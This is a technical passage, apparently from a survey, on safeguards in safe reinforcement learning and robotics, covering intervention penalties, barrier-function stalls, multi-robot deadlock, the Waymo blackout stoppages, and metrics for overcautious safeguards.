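Some designers want to remove the safeguard after training, for example because it needs a simulator or a large computer that the finished robot will not have. The policy must then learn to act safely without it. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) propose a method for this, SAILR, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. When the safeguard intervenes, a backup policy brings the real system to safety, but the learner's record of the episode ends with the rejected action and a reward of −1.

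All ordinary rewards in SAILR lie between 0 and 1, so the agent never gains by triggering the safeguard to end an episode early. The deduction of 1 is also small enough that the beginner in the crash example still gains by moving. If the safeguard stops the 20% of attempts that would have crashed, moving earns an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8, compared with −2 under a deduction of 50.

The loss is larger when the agent expects more future reward. Suppose it can earn 1 at every step by staying where it is, with a discount of 0.99, so its discounted future reward is 100. On a route with a 5% chance of triggering the safeguard, it then loses about 5 points in expectation, so it will take the route only if it gains more than that by doing so.

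SAILR's monitor also differs from Recovery RL's. It rejects an action only if the action's estimated risk exceeds the backup policy's by more than a margin $\eta$. Suppose a robot has slid onto ice, where every action, including the backup's, carries a 40% risk of a fall. A monitor with a fixed threshold of 30% would reject every action and hand control to a backup that is no safer. SAILR's monitor would let the task policy act, because its actions are no riskier than the backup's. The margin has to be tiny, though, because small extra risks can add up to as much as $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ over an episode. With a discount of 0.99, a margin of 0.0001 can add one percentage point to the probability of failure.

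Some action always passes this test, since the safest available action is never riskier than the backup's choice. The best policy for the modified task therefore never triggers the safeguard, and removing the safeguard changes nothing for it. Real training only gets close to the best policy. If a policy falls short of it by $\varepsilon$, and $R$ is the size of the deduction, Wagener and colleagues prove two limits for using this policy without the safeguard:

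$$\text{lost return} \le \left(R + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)P + \varepsilon$$

$$\text{failure probability} \le p + \frac{\varepsilon}{R}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the best unprotected policy would have triggered the safeguard, and $p$ is the failure probability of the learned policy with the safeguard on. With a discount of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If $P$ is 1%, the safeguard lowers the return by about 1 point, but if $P$ is 30%, it may lower it by about 30. An overcautious monitor therefore still affects the policy after the designer has removed the monitor.

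The limit on failures is weak when $R$ is small. A policy only 1 point short of the best has $\varepsilon = 1$, and with $R = 1$ the second formula allows a failure probability of 100%. Raising $R$ to 100 reduces the extra risk to 1%, but when $P$ is 30% it also doubles the possible loss of return, from about 30 points to 60. A designer who wants to remove the safeguard therefore still has to choose how heavily to penalise the agent.

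These are worst cases, and results in practice can be much better. In simulated robotics tasks, Wagener and colleagues found that SAILR had only a small fraction as many unsafe training runs as the methods they compared it with. It also learned policies that performed well and were safe to use without the safeguard.

### Dependence on the safeguard

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, ten in each of 88 set-ups, then tested each one with and without its safeguard to measure the effect of removing it. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and must stay below a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. The safeguard enforces this limit.

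The table shows results for two-dimensional docking with PPO and a safeguard that switches to a backup controller when a formula says it must:

| Training | Docked, safeguard on | Docked, safeguard off | Steps per episode, off | Steps over a limit, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 261 | 132 |
| No safeguard, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 759 | 1.1 |
| Safeguard, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 230 | 155 |
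| Safeguard, intervention penalty | 88% | 89% | 703 | 1.2 |
| Safeguard, learning from corrected actions | 0% | 0% | 18 | 18 |

Without their safeguard, the agents in the third row docked almost as often, but they broke a speed limit on about two thirds of their steps. They had learned to rely on the safeguard to limit their speed. When the safeguard was one that simulates its backup controller instead of using a formula, the agents also relied on it to dock. Their docking rate fell from 92% to 34% when the researchers switched it off.

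An intervention penalty largely fixed this in the set-up in the table. The penalty was only 0.001 per step, compared with a reward of 1 for docking and a loss of 1 for running out of time, so an agent that froze to avoid it would have lost far more than one that kept triggering the safeguard. But the penalty did slow the agents down. With the safeguard on, penalised agents took an average of 710 steps per episode and unpenalised ones 349, with similar docking rates. Both groups had to obey the same speed limits, so much of the extra time was caution that the safeguard did not require.

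The penalty does not reliably prevent agents from depending on the safeguard. With the simulating safeguard in two dimensions, penalised agents' docking rate still fell from 73% to 46% when the safeguard was removed. In three dimensions, they docked about 90% of the time with or without it. Even within one set-up, some training runs produced dependent agents and others did not. On the pendulum, ordinary PPO agents did equally well with and without the safeguard.

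In the last row of the table, the algorithm treated the corrected action as the policy's own choice. PPO trained this way never learned to dock, and on the pendulum it averaged 307 out of 1,000 without the safeguard, compared with about 988 for the other PPO agents. Recovery RL avoids this by relabelling each step with the action the policy proposed.

Hamilton and colleagues attribute the advantage of switching safeguards over minimal corrections to more varied data. A switching safeguard intervenes only at the last moment, so the agent sees more of the results of its own actions. Minimal corrections start earlier and steer different attempts along similar paths. In the docking tasks, minimal corrections led to success sooner but to lower returns.

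One result counts against safeguards. Across all tasks, agents trained with a penalty for violations and no safeguard were consistently among the best when every agent was tested alone. The penalty was substantial. On the tabulated task, it would have taken about 20 points per episode, 20 times the reward for docking, from the agents trained with neither a safeguard nor a penalty. The penalty did not make agents freeze, probably because a spacecraft can avoid violations by slowing down while still making progress, and receives a little reward for every metre it gains. Where violations in a simulator are harmless and an untrained agent can easily avoid them, a penalty may be enough. Hamilton and colleagues recommend a safeguard with an intervention penalty when the training itself has to be safe.

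The choice of algorithm also matters, but the evidence conflicts. Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO, which learns only from its latest attempts, gained more from a safeguard than SAC, which stores old attempts and reuses them. In the two-dimensional docking task, SAC agents hardly ever docked under any of the five kinds of training. When trained with an intervention penalty, they drifted until time ran out in almost every episode. The researchers note that the reward had been designed with PPO in mind.

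*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Its agents choose a control action and how long to hold it, and they earn more reward for longer intervals. A safeguard replaces risky choices with a backup action held for the shortest interval. On a pendulum, DQN, which also reuses old data, learned to hold actions for 0.397 seconds on average, while PPO averaged only about 0.09 seconds. Depending on the reward settings, PPO either settled on the shortest interval or kept making choices that the safeguard overrode.

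Haroon and colleagues argue that algorithms with a memory learn more from rare, large penalties. The size of the penalty may matter as much. Haroon's team deducted 100 for each override, while the rest of the reward could reach at most 18 per step. Hamilton and colleagues deducted 1 in their pendulum task, where a step could earn up to 5, and PPO learned well. The tasks also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but retreating to the shortest interval is what one would expect from an overpenalised agent.

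The same experiments also support using a safeguard rather than penalizing violations. Haroon and colleagues trained DQN with an adjustable multiplier on the same safety condition. Its intervals were 21% to 52% shorter than those of the agents with the safeguard, and it still committed hard violations up to 35% of the time.

### Keeping the safeguard or removing it

A designer who plans to remove the safeguard has to train the task policy to avoid at least some unsafe actions on its own, through a penalty or by ending episodes early. The designer must then run the final test without the safeguard, using a simulator if failures would do harm, and count violations as well as completed tasks. If the safeguard can stay, the policy does not need to be safe on its own, and its dependence on the safeguard matters only if the safeguard might fail.

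*Turning Safety into Competence*, published in September 2026, shows the benefit of training a task policy with the safeguard that will remain in place after training. Four-legged robots played a touchdown game in which a robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers first trained a safeguard against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the task policy with that safeguard running, without penalizing interventions or giving the policy information about how the safeguard worked. The policy learned to choose tactics that avoided unnecessary corrections.

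They compared this policy with four others that had trained without the safeguard, and then gave those four the same safeguard for the matches. These are the results for a version of the game with an attacker and a defender:

| Training without the safeguard | Wins, no safeguard | Wins, safeguard added | Safe matches, no safeguard | Safe matches, safeguard added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
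| Fixed penalty | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| CPO | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Adjustable multiplier | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |

The policy trained with the safeguard won 77.5% of its matches and was safe in 87.9%. Adding the safeguard late lowered the win rates of three of the other four policies by 10 to 22 percentage points, and one of them became no safer. In a symmetric version of the game, where both robots tried to score, adding it late changed win rates by at most 7.4 points, but the policy trained with the safeguard still won 76.5% of its matches, against 57% or less for every other policy. The researchers explain that policies trained without the safeguard keep proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the safeguard keeps interrupting them.

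The separation theorem doesn't strictly apply here because the safeguard was a learned approximation. About one match in eight still ended in a violation by the protected robot. But the result fits the theorem, which requires the same safeguard in training and in use. It also shows that an intervention penalty is not always necessary when the safeguard stays on after training. It makes sense to train without a penalty first, and to add a small one that grows with the size of the correction only if frequent interventions limit the agent's performance.

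The robot trained with the safeguard played ten trials as attacker and ten as defender against a human. It scored in 70% of its attacks and held out until time ran out in 70% of its defences, and it avoided violations in 80% of the attacks and 90% of the defences. The robot trained with CPO avoided all violations in defence by wandering passively across the field, and the human scored every time.

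## When the safeguard itself stalls the agent

The four-legged robot in the touchdown game had learned tactics that its safeguard rarely had to correct. A safeguard can completely stall a task policy that has not learned such tactics, even if the policy was never penalised.

### A robot stuck at a wall

Suppose a robot can set its velocity directly and stop instantly. Its goal is at (3, 0), in metres. The task policy outputs a velocity equal to the remaining distance in each direction, so the robot heads straight for the goal and slows as it approaches. A flat wall with its face at x = −1 blocks the way. The safeguard is the barrier-function program described earlier, which makes the smallest change to the velocity that keeps the robot out of the wall.

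When the robot touches the wall at (−1, 0.3), the policy proposes a velocity of (4, −0.3), which is 4 metres per second forward and 0.3 sideways. The safeguard removes the forward part and leaves (0, −0.3). The robot slides along the wall to (−1, 0), where the policy proposes (4, 0). The safeguard reduces this to zero, so the robot stays there permanently, even if the wall ends only a metre to either side.

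This safeguard is least-restrictive because it blocks only velocities that would take the robot into the wall. The robot still stalls because it needs a large detour, which a safeguard that makes the smallest possible change at each moment will never produce.

A nudge doesn't help either. If someone pushes the robot half a metre along the wall, the policy proposes to move back at half a metre per second, and the safeguard allows it. A steady sideways push would have to exceed 1 metre per second to move the robot past the end of the wall.

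If the obstacle is instead a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0), its nearest point to the robot is again (−1, 0), and a robot that arrives exactly there also stops. But if the robot is 1 centimetre off the line, the corrected velocity carries it further from the stopping point. After one second it is about 20 centimetres off, and it then slides around the disc and reaches the goal.

The difference arises because, with this policy, the corrected motion along an obstacle always brings the robot closer to the goal. On the flat wall, (−1, 0) is the point closest to the goal, so the robot slides towards it from both sides. On the disc, it is the point furthest from the goal, so after any deviation the robot slides away from that point.

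### When a stopping point exists

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give a general condition for such stopping points, which they call *undesired equilibria*. They start with a controller that would reach its goal from anywhere if there were no safeguard. With the safeguard running, a state $x_*$ is an undesired equilibrium exactly when

$$h(x_*) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde f(x_*) = \delta\, g\, G^{-1} g^\top \nabla h(x_*) \quad\text{for some } \delta < 0$$

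Here $h$ is the barrier function, $\tilde f$ is the motion the controller would produce on its own, $g$ describes how actions affect the state, and $G$ sets the safeguard's weight on changes to each part of the action. The gradient $\nabla h$ points straight into the safe set. For the robot, $g$ and $G$ drop out, and the condition means the robot is touching the obstacle and its policy's proposed action would drive it directly into the obstacle. At (−1, 0), the gradient is (−1, 0) and the proposal (4, 0) is −4 times that, so the robot stops. At (−1, 0.3), the proposal (4, −0.3) is not a multiple of the gradient, so the robot keeps moving.

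Retuning the barrier function can't remove the stopping point. On the edge of the safe set, the barrier condition doesn't let $h$ fall, whatever the value of $\gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ only gets the robot to the wall sooner. A different barrier function for the same safe set may have a steeper gradient at the edge, but the gradient points in the same direction, and $\delta$ changes to compensate. *Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability* (2024) also concludes that undesired equilibria appear only at the edge of the safe set, and that switching to another barrier function changes neither how many there are nor where they lie.

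Mestres and colleagues also count the stopping points for systems with two state variables. They assume each one is either stable, like the one at the wall, or a *saddle*, like the one at the disc. A saddle traps only the robots that start on one curve. Around a single bounded obstacle, the total $k$ is odd, with $(k+1)/2$ saddles and $(k-1)/2$ stable points. The disc has one saddle and no stable point. A short wall with rounded corners has three stopping points: a stable one in the middle of its face and a saddle near each front corner. If the safe set is a closed region without holes, the total is even and half of the points are stable.

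With a bounded obstacle, no safe controller of this kind can reach the goal from every starting point. The best a designer can achieve is a single saddle, and even a round obstacle doesn't guarantee that. If the policy in the disc example corrected sideways errors more than four times as strongly as forward ones, it would pull the robot back to the stopping point at (−1, 0), making that point stable.

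A safeguard can stall a robot even in a round room with no obstacles. In one example from Mestres and colleagues, the goal is at (0, 0) and the state must stay within a disc of radius √10 around (0, 2). The controller takes a curved route to the goal, and at (3, 3), on the edge of the disc, it outputs (9, 3), which points straight out of the disc. The safeguard cancels that output, and the system stays at (3, 3). The output of a controller that headed straight for the goal would never point out of the disc.

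A safeguard can also keep an agent moving without letting it reach its goal. Mestres and colleagues construct a three-dimensional system that circles an obstacle forever, and here too changing the barrier function doesn't help. In two dimensions, a large enough $\gamma$ rules out such loops. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) studies flat constraints, like the wall, and gives conditions under which a safeguard creates undesired equilibria, lets the state grow without bound, or lets the system reach its goal from any starting state.

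### Ways around the wall and what they cost

The stopping point depends on the controller's output, so one remedy is to change the controller. Suppose the robot's policy adds half a metre per second of sideways speed for every metre the robot still has to go forward. At (−1, 0) the policy outputs (4, 2), which the safeguard reduces to (0, 2). The robot then slides along the wall towards (−1, 2), and if the wall ends at 1 metre, it passes the end and reaches the goal. However, this policy makes the robot take a curved route even when nothing is in the way, and a wall that extends 3 metres to the side would still trap it.

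Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, automate the search for a better controller. They simulate the robot with its safeguard from 512 random starting points and adjust the controller, the value of $\gamma$ and the weights in $G$ to bring the robot closer to the goal. Each update also keeps the controller able to reach the goal when there is no obstacle. In a round room, the original controller had two undesired equilibria, one of them stable, and training removed both. In a box with five elliptical obstacles, it had three stable undesired equilibria and one unstable one. After training, only unstable ones remained, and the robot reached the goal from every sampled starting point.

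The method needs a model of the system and many simulated runs, and Chen and colleagues have developed it only for linear systems with linear controllers. When there are several obstacles, they merge all the constraints into one smooth barrier function. This keeps the computation manageable but makes the safe set slightly smaller. With some obstacles, no linear controller can prevent stalling. Mestres and colleagues describe a hook-shaped obstacle and a system with a single control input for which every linear controller that reaches the goal in open space leaves a stable stopping point. They do not rule out a nonlinear controller that avoids it.

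Another option is to restrict the safe set to a region that the controller would not leave even without the safeguard. Mestres and colleagues prove that such a region contains no undesired equilibria, because the safeguard never has to act there. But the robot then loses access to everything outside the region, so the method is still cautious, now because the safe set is smaller.

A planner can find the way around the wall directly, as some fallbacks that keep working do, but only if its plans are long enough. Suppose the goal is 4 metres straight ahead, behind a thin wall that ends 3 metres to the side. When the robot reaches the end of the wall, it is 5 metres from the goal, and it has to travel another metre to get back to 4. A planner that compares only the distance to the goal at the end of each plan will therefore keep the robot where it is unless its plans cover more than 4 metres.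 Longer plans take more computing time and need a map of what lies beyond the wall.

The designer can also train the task policy with the safeguard active. By the separation theorem, the best policy in this setting still goes around the wall, but the agent has to discover it. Because of action aliasing, the agent can learn only from the sideways part of the actions it proposes at the wall. If the reward is based on distance to the goal, the first steps of the detour also earn less than standing still. A robot that always starts in front of a long wall may need a lot of exploration to find the end.

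### Chattering and smooth blending

A system can also stall while moving. Suppose a task policy drives a robot forward at 0.5 metres per second, and a fallback controller backs it away at the same speed whenever it is within 0.4 metres of an obstacle. If the system checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the robot moves back and forth by about 5 centimetres without advancing. This rapid switching is called *chattering*. Requiring 0.8 metres of clearance before the task policy regains control lengthens the cycle to about 1.6 seconds, but the robot still makes no progress.

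Cao and colleagues replace the switch with a gradual transition in a method from June 2026 called AutoSafe. They are concerned mainly with the effect of abrupt switching on learning. The robot carries out a weighted average of the two proposals:

$$\tilde a = (1-\lambda)\,a_{task} + \lambda\,a_{safe}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-m)}-1}{e^{p}-1}$$

Here $m$ is the safety margin, scaled so that it is 1 well inside the safe set and 0 on the edge. The weight $\lambda$ of the safe action rises from 0 to 1 as the margin shrinks, so the safe controller takes over completely at the edge. A larger $p$ delays this rise. At half the full margin, the safe action has a weight of 27% if $p$ is 2 but only 5% if $p$ is 6. The agent learns $p$ together with its policy. Averaging the actions also reduces random exploration near the edge because it scales down the task policy's noise.

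The researchers compared AutoSafe with a Simplex safeguard, which switches abruptly, on four simulated tasks with five training runs each:

| Task | Return, abrupt switching | Violations, abrupt switching | Return, AutoSafe | Violations, AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 384.5 | 0 | 477.7 | 0 |
| Regulating blood sugar | −124.0 | 0 | −131.2 | 0 |
| Flying a quadrotor to a goal | 17.5 | 50.0 | 740.8 | 0 |
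| Steering a four-legged robot | 1,880.5 | 0.2 | 2,015.2 | 0 |

The advantage was large only on the quadrotor. Abrupt switching did slightly better on the blood sugar task, and the difference for the four-legged robot was well within the variation between runs. AutoSafe also learned on a real cart-pole system, running on a small onboard computer that chose 50 actions per second.

Another experiment more closely resembles the stalled robot case. The safe controller always pulled the cart to the centre of its track, but the task was to hold it 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres from the centre. When switching was abrupt and the target was off-centre, the rate of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, and the critic's errors rose sharply. With AutoSafe, the agent gradually relied less on the safe controller. It also learned a higher $p$ when the target was further away, which delayed the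 intervention.

Blending doesn't remove the conflict between the two controllers, though. If the task policy keeps proposing 0.5 metres per second forward and the safe controller proposes the same speed backward, the blended speed is zero when $\lambda$ is one half. With $p$ at 2, the robot comes to rest at 28% of the full margin, and with $p$ at 6, at about 12%. The robot no longer chatters, but it stays stuck unless the task policy learns to go another way.

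### Deadlock between robots

When several robots each have a safeguard, they can block one another. Suppose two robots drive straight at each other, each with a goal behind the other, and their safeguards keep them a metre apart. To each robot, the other is a round obstacle with a radius of 1 metre. If they meet exactly head-on, both stop, but the stopping point is unstable, so a small sideways deviation lets them slide past each other.

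When two robots meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass, both stay where they are until one backs up, which neither task policy proposes and neither safeguard requires. Four robots at a crossroads can get stuck in a similar way if each gives way to the one on its right. In both cases, nobody is in danger and every robot is following its rules.

Choi and colleagues list deadlocks among the known drawbacks of safeguards based on barrier functions. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (2017) resolves some deadlocks by adding small, consistent perturbations, so that the robots all turn to the same side. This works when robots meet head-on but not in a narrow corridor, where they need a rule about which one backs up. Such a rule requires communication or a shared convention, and a robot with low priority may have to wait a long time.

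### The freezing robot problem

People make the problem harder because a robot can only guess where they will go. Suppose two people are walking side by side towards a robot, 2 metres apart, and the robot needs a 1-metre gap to pass between them. If the robot's uncertainty about each person's sideways position grows by 0.2 metres per second, the gap it can count on shrinks by 0.4 metres per second and reaches 1 metre after 2.5 seconds. If the robot would meet them later than that, it rejects the path between them. With more people, it may reject every path and stand still.

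Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. They argued that the main cause is that the robot predicts each person's path as if the robot weren't there, so it doesn't account for people moving aside to let it through. Predicting each person's movements more accurately doesn't fix this. If the two people are only 0.8 metres apart, a robot that knows their current course perfectly will still find no gap, whereas a person in its place would usually get through because the others would move aside a little. Trautman and Krause therefore developed a model that predicts the paths of the people and the robot together.

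In a later study of 488 runs among real crowds, Trautman, Ma, Murray and Krause (2015) found that a robot using an extended version of this model did about as well as one steered by a human operator, at densities of nearly 0.8 people per square metre. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Leaving out cooperation made the robot less safe as well as more likely to freeze.

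This lesson is harder to apply to a safeguard. A monitor that relies on people making room can accept many more actions, but its assurance fails if they don't, and someone looking at a phone may not step aside. A designer can instead let the task policy rely on cooperation while the safeguard checks only that the robot can still stop in time. The robot can then move into a gap that is just opening, as long as it moves slowly enough to stop if the gap closes.

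### Driverless cars that stop in traffic

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Driverless Waymo taxis stopped at junctions. According to Fortune (2025), some blinked their hazard lights and stopped without crossing, while others stopped in the middle and forced other cars to swerve around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains the delays. The company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. On the day of the outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up and some cars waited too long for a reply. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

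The cars' fallback was to wait for a person, so the number of available people limited how many cars could use it at once. In a hypothetical case, 10 employees who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, waits are short. At 40, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and a car that asks for help after 10 minutes has to wait another 10 minutes. A test with a single car at a dark junction would not reveal this delay.

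The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance was 40 minutes late, and stalled cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo's representative had earlier told the state regulator that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

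SFCTA reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. A count of stoppages is more plausible than a count of cars, because Waymo had only hundreds of cars in the city and one car can stop several times.

The backlog is the best-supported cause, since Waymo acknowledged it publicly and to both the regulator and the city, but it is less clear how many of the stoppages it explains. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) links the stalled cars to a loss of contact with remote staff, because the outage also affected mobile networks. That is an inference, and Waymo instead blames the number of requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff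 to cars or how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay a lack of staff caused.

A car's behavior while it waits matters as much as how long it waits. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, distinguishes a system that keeps moving safely or reaches a "minimal risk condition" from one that just pauses. The term comes from the industry standard for driving automation, and Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as such a condition. A car that stops in a traffic lane may be at little risk itself while it delays an ambulance. A safe set that covers only the car's own collisions leaves out this harm.

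Waymo has since changed the monitor as well as the fallback. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, and Wang quotes its director of product management as saying that cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at traffic lights that have lost power. This removes many of the requests that caused the backlog, but it also removes a human check, so the cars must be able to judge these junctions themselves.

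Other mass stoppages had different or unknown causes. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars again blocked streets in San Francisco, and *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some had run out of charge. *美国自动驾驶出租车独立日趴窝Waymo回应* (箫雨) gives Waymo's explanation that heavy traffic and an unplanned road closure had trapped them, and their batteries ran down while they idled. If so, the traffic stopped these cars, not a safeguard. In Wuhan, China, more than 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped on the evening of 31 March 2026, and some passengers were stuck inside for up to 90 minutes. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) gives no established cause. So many simultaneous stops suggest a shared fault, but they don't show whether a safeguard triggered them.

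Too little caution has also caused trouble. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 because of problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where a person directs traffic. California had banned the cars from its freeways earlier that month after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a moving police roadblock. During the power cut, police officers had directed traffic by hand at some junctions, so a car that no longer asks for help at a dark traffic light must still recognise an officer signalling it to stop.

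## Measuring whether caution has fallen or moved

After the San Francisco power cut, outsiders could not tell why Waymo's cars had stood still for so long, because the company did not disclose the relevant figures. Someone judging a finished system needs to know how often it gets stuck, which part is in control when it does, and whether the actions the safeguard blocked would have done harm.

### What to record

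The tester first fixes a list of starting states from which a safe route to the goal exists, because a robot with no safe route should stop. Each run then ends in success, a violation or a time-out. *DiffCVaR* (2026), which presents a method for avoiding moving obstacles, counts the three separately but averages completion time over successful runs only. This can make a system that gives up on difficult runs look faster than one that finishes them. Suppose one robot finishes ten runs in 50 seconds each, while another finishes the five easy ones in 30 seconds each and times out after 100 seconds on the rest. The second robot averages 30 seconds over its successful runs, but 65 seconds if unfinished runs count at the time limit.

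A robot can rarely time out and still collide often. In *TASC*, Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to cross a room among simulated pedestrians, and deducted as much for a time-out as for a collision. In 30,000 test runs, the robot timed out in less than 0.5% of runs at every crowd size, but it hit a pedestrian in 4.5% of runs with five people in the room and 17.4% with ten.

*Idle time* is the share of steps on which the system makes no progress. The tester can track the remaining distance along a safe route and count a step as idle if that distance has not shrunk over the past few seconds. Speed is a poor measure because a robot can shuffle back and forth without getting any closer to its goal.

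*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a step as an intervention only if the safeguard changes the action by more than a small tolerance, so that rounding errors aren't counted. It also records how often the filter had to relax its own limits. With a mask, the agent chooses only from permitted actions, so there are no rejected actions to count. Krasowski and colleagues instead compared the average size of the set of permitted actions with its size at the system's resting point.

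Evaluations should report time under fallback control separately from the number of interventions, because one intervention can last many steps. If the fallback is in control most of the time, it is effectively doing the task. In one experiment by Haroon and colleagues, when the agent could no longer choose how long to hold each action, the safeguard intervened on 80.6% of steps and the system behaved like a conventional controller.

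### Replaying the blocked actions

To count unnecessary interventions, the tester needs a simulator and a log of the full state before each intervention. The tester restores that state, carries out the blocked action and then lets the fallback take over. If nothing goes wrong, the intervention counts as unnecessary.

In an invented log of 10,000 steps with 1,500 interventions, the intervention rate is 15%. If 900 of the blocked actions prove safe on replay, 60% of the interventions (900/1,500) were unnecessary.

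Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, labelled actions this way for a ball rolling through a simulated maze. Each action consisted of five pushes, followed by ten braking actions. They called it dangerous if the ball touched a wall or a movable block at any point. They checked 2,500 of these simulations, and the ball always came to rest without a later collision, so the replays were long enough.

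Their main measure is the share of safe actions that the safeguard refuses, which has a different denominator. If all 8,500 accepted actions in the invented log were safe, the safeguard refused 900 of 9,400 safe proposals, or 9.6%. For language models, *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) counts whole answers instead. Its false-alarm rate is the share of answers that the filter altered, out of those that would have been safe without it.

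The tester should report both the 60% and the 9.6%, because the 60% also depends on the task policy. Suppose a safeguard blocks every dangerous action and 10% of the safe ones. If a clumsy policy proposes 5,000 dangerous actions in 10,000 steps, the safeguard intervenes 5,500 times, and 9% of those interventions are unnecessary. If a skilled policy proposes only 100 dangerous actions in as many steps, the safeguard intervenes 1,090 times, and 91% of those interventions are unnecessary, even though the safeguard is no stricter than before.

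Chance can also distort the result. If each of the 1,500 blocked actions carried a 40% risk of a crash, about 900 would look safe when replayed once, even though every intervention was justified. In a random environment, the tester has to replay each action many times. It takes about 300 replays of an action, all without a crash, to show with 95% confidence that its risk is below 1%.

The result also depends on what follows the blocked action in the replay. If a weak fallback takes over, many harmless actions end badly, and the interventions look necessary. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) uses a stricter standard, in which a filter should override an action only if there is probably no safe way to continue after it. The filter searches for a safe continuation by sampling many sequences of actions, and a tester can do the same on replay. Finding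 a safe sequence shows that the intervention was avoidable, but failing to find one does not prove that it was necessary.

Replay is also subject to the simulator's errors. If simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones, dangerous actions will appear safe, and recorded pedestrians will not step aside or stop as real ones might. Even an accurate replay tests one action at a time, so it does not show what would have happened if the safeguard had accepted all 900 actions. It also does not show whether rejecting them affected the robots' tasks. Some may not have been useful, and hundreds may have come from a single robot stuck at a wall.

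For small systems, designers can sometimes compute the true safe set and check the safeguard against it. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) reports how often each method labels unsafe states as safe and safe states as unsafe. In its running example, the learned safeguards underestimated the safe set, but the system using them still passed many gates on a course while staying safe. A safeguard can therefore exclude safe states that the task doesn't require.

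### Scores that hide freezing

Recovery RL's main score is the number of successes divided by the number of violations. To avoid dividing by zero, Thananjeyan and colleagues add 1 to both:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{violations} + 1}$$

An agent that never moves has no successes and no violations, so it scores 1. An agent with 100 successes and 200 violations scores 101/201, or about 0.5, which ranks it below the agent that did nothing. Thananjeyan and colleagues also tuned every algorithm to maximise this score, so the problem affects more than the final ranking. They report successes and violations separately, so readers can check that Recovery RL did not get the best score by staying still.

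Counting only violations can make a penalty look successful even when the agent rarely completes its task. In the two-dimensional docking task of Hamilton and colleagues, a penalty cut one type of agent's violations from 375 to 18 per episode, but those agents docked only 0.5% of the time.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), which tests safeguards for robot arms, reports a safe-success rate, the share of runs in which the arm completes its task without a collision. An arm that never moves scores 0. If the rate is 60%, the other 40% of runs could have ended in collisions or stalls, so the tester still needs a separate count of each.

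Another remedy is to divide violations by the number of opportunities to commit one. A robot arm that never picks up a glass cannot drop it, so counting dropped glasses per run would make it look careful. *SafeManip* (2026) therefore also reports violations per event that makes a safety rule apply. In its two benchmarks, both measures ranked the models in the same order, so inactivity had not distorted the per-run ranking.

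For agents that are still learning, *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) counts the falls before a simulated robot first reaches a set reward and stays there. A robot that never reaches that reward counts as unsolved, however rarely it falls. Its task policy learns from rewards only on steps where it was in control, but it also learns to imitate the recovery policy's actions from successful recoveries. On a four-legged robot called Ant, 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall, but SafeExplorer reached the target reward in all ten training runs, while the five methods compared with it never did. The falls count assumes that a recovery controller already exists.

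### Comparisons that locate the caution

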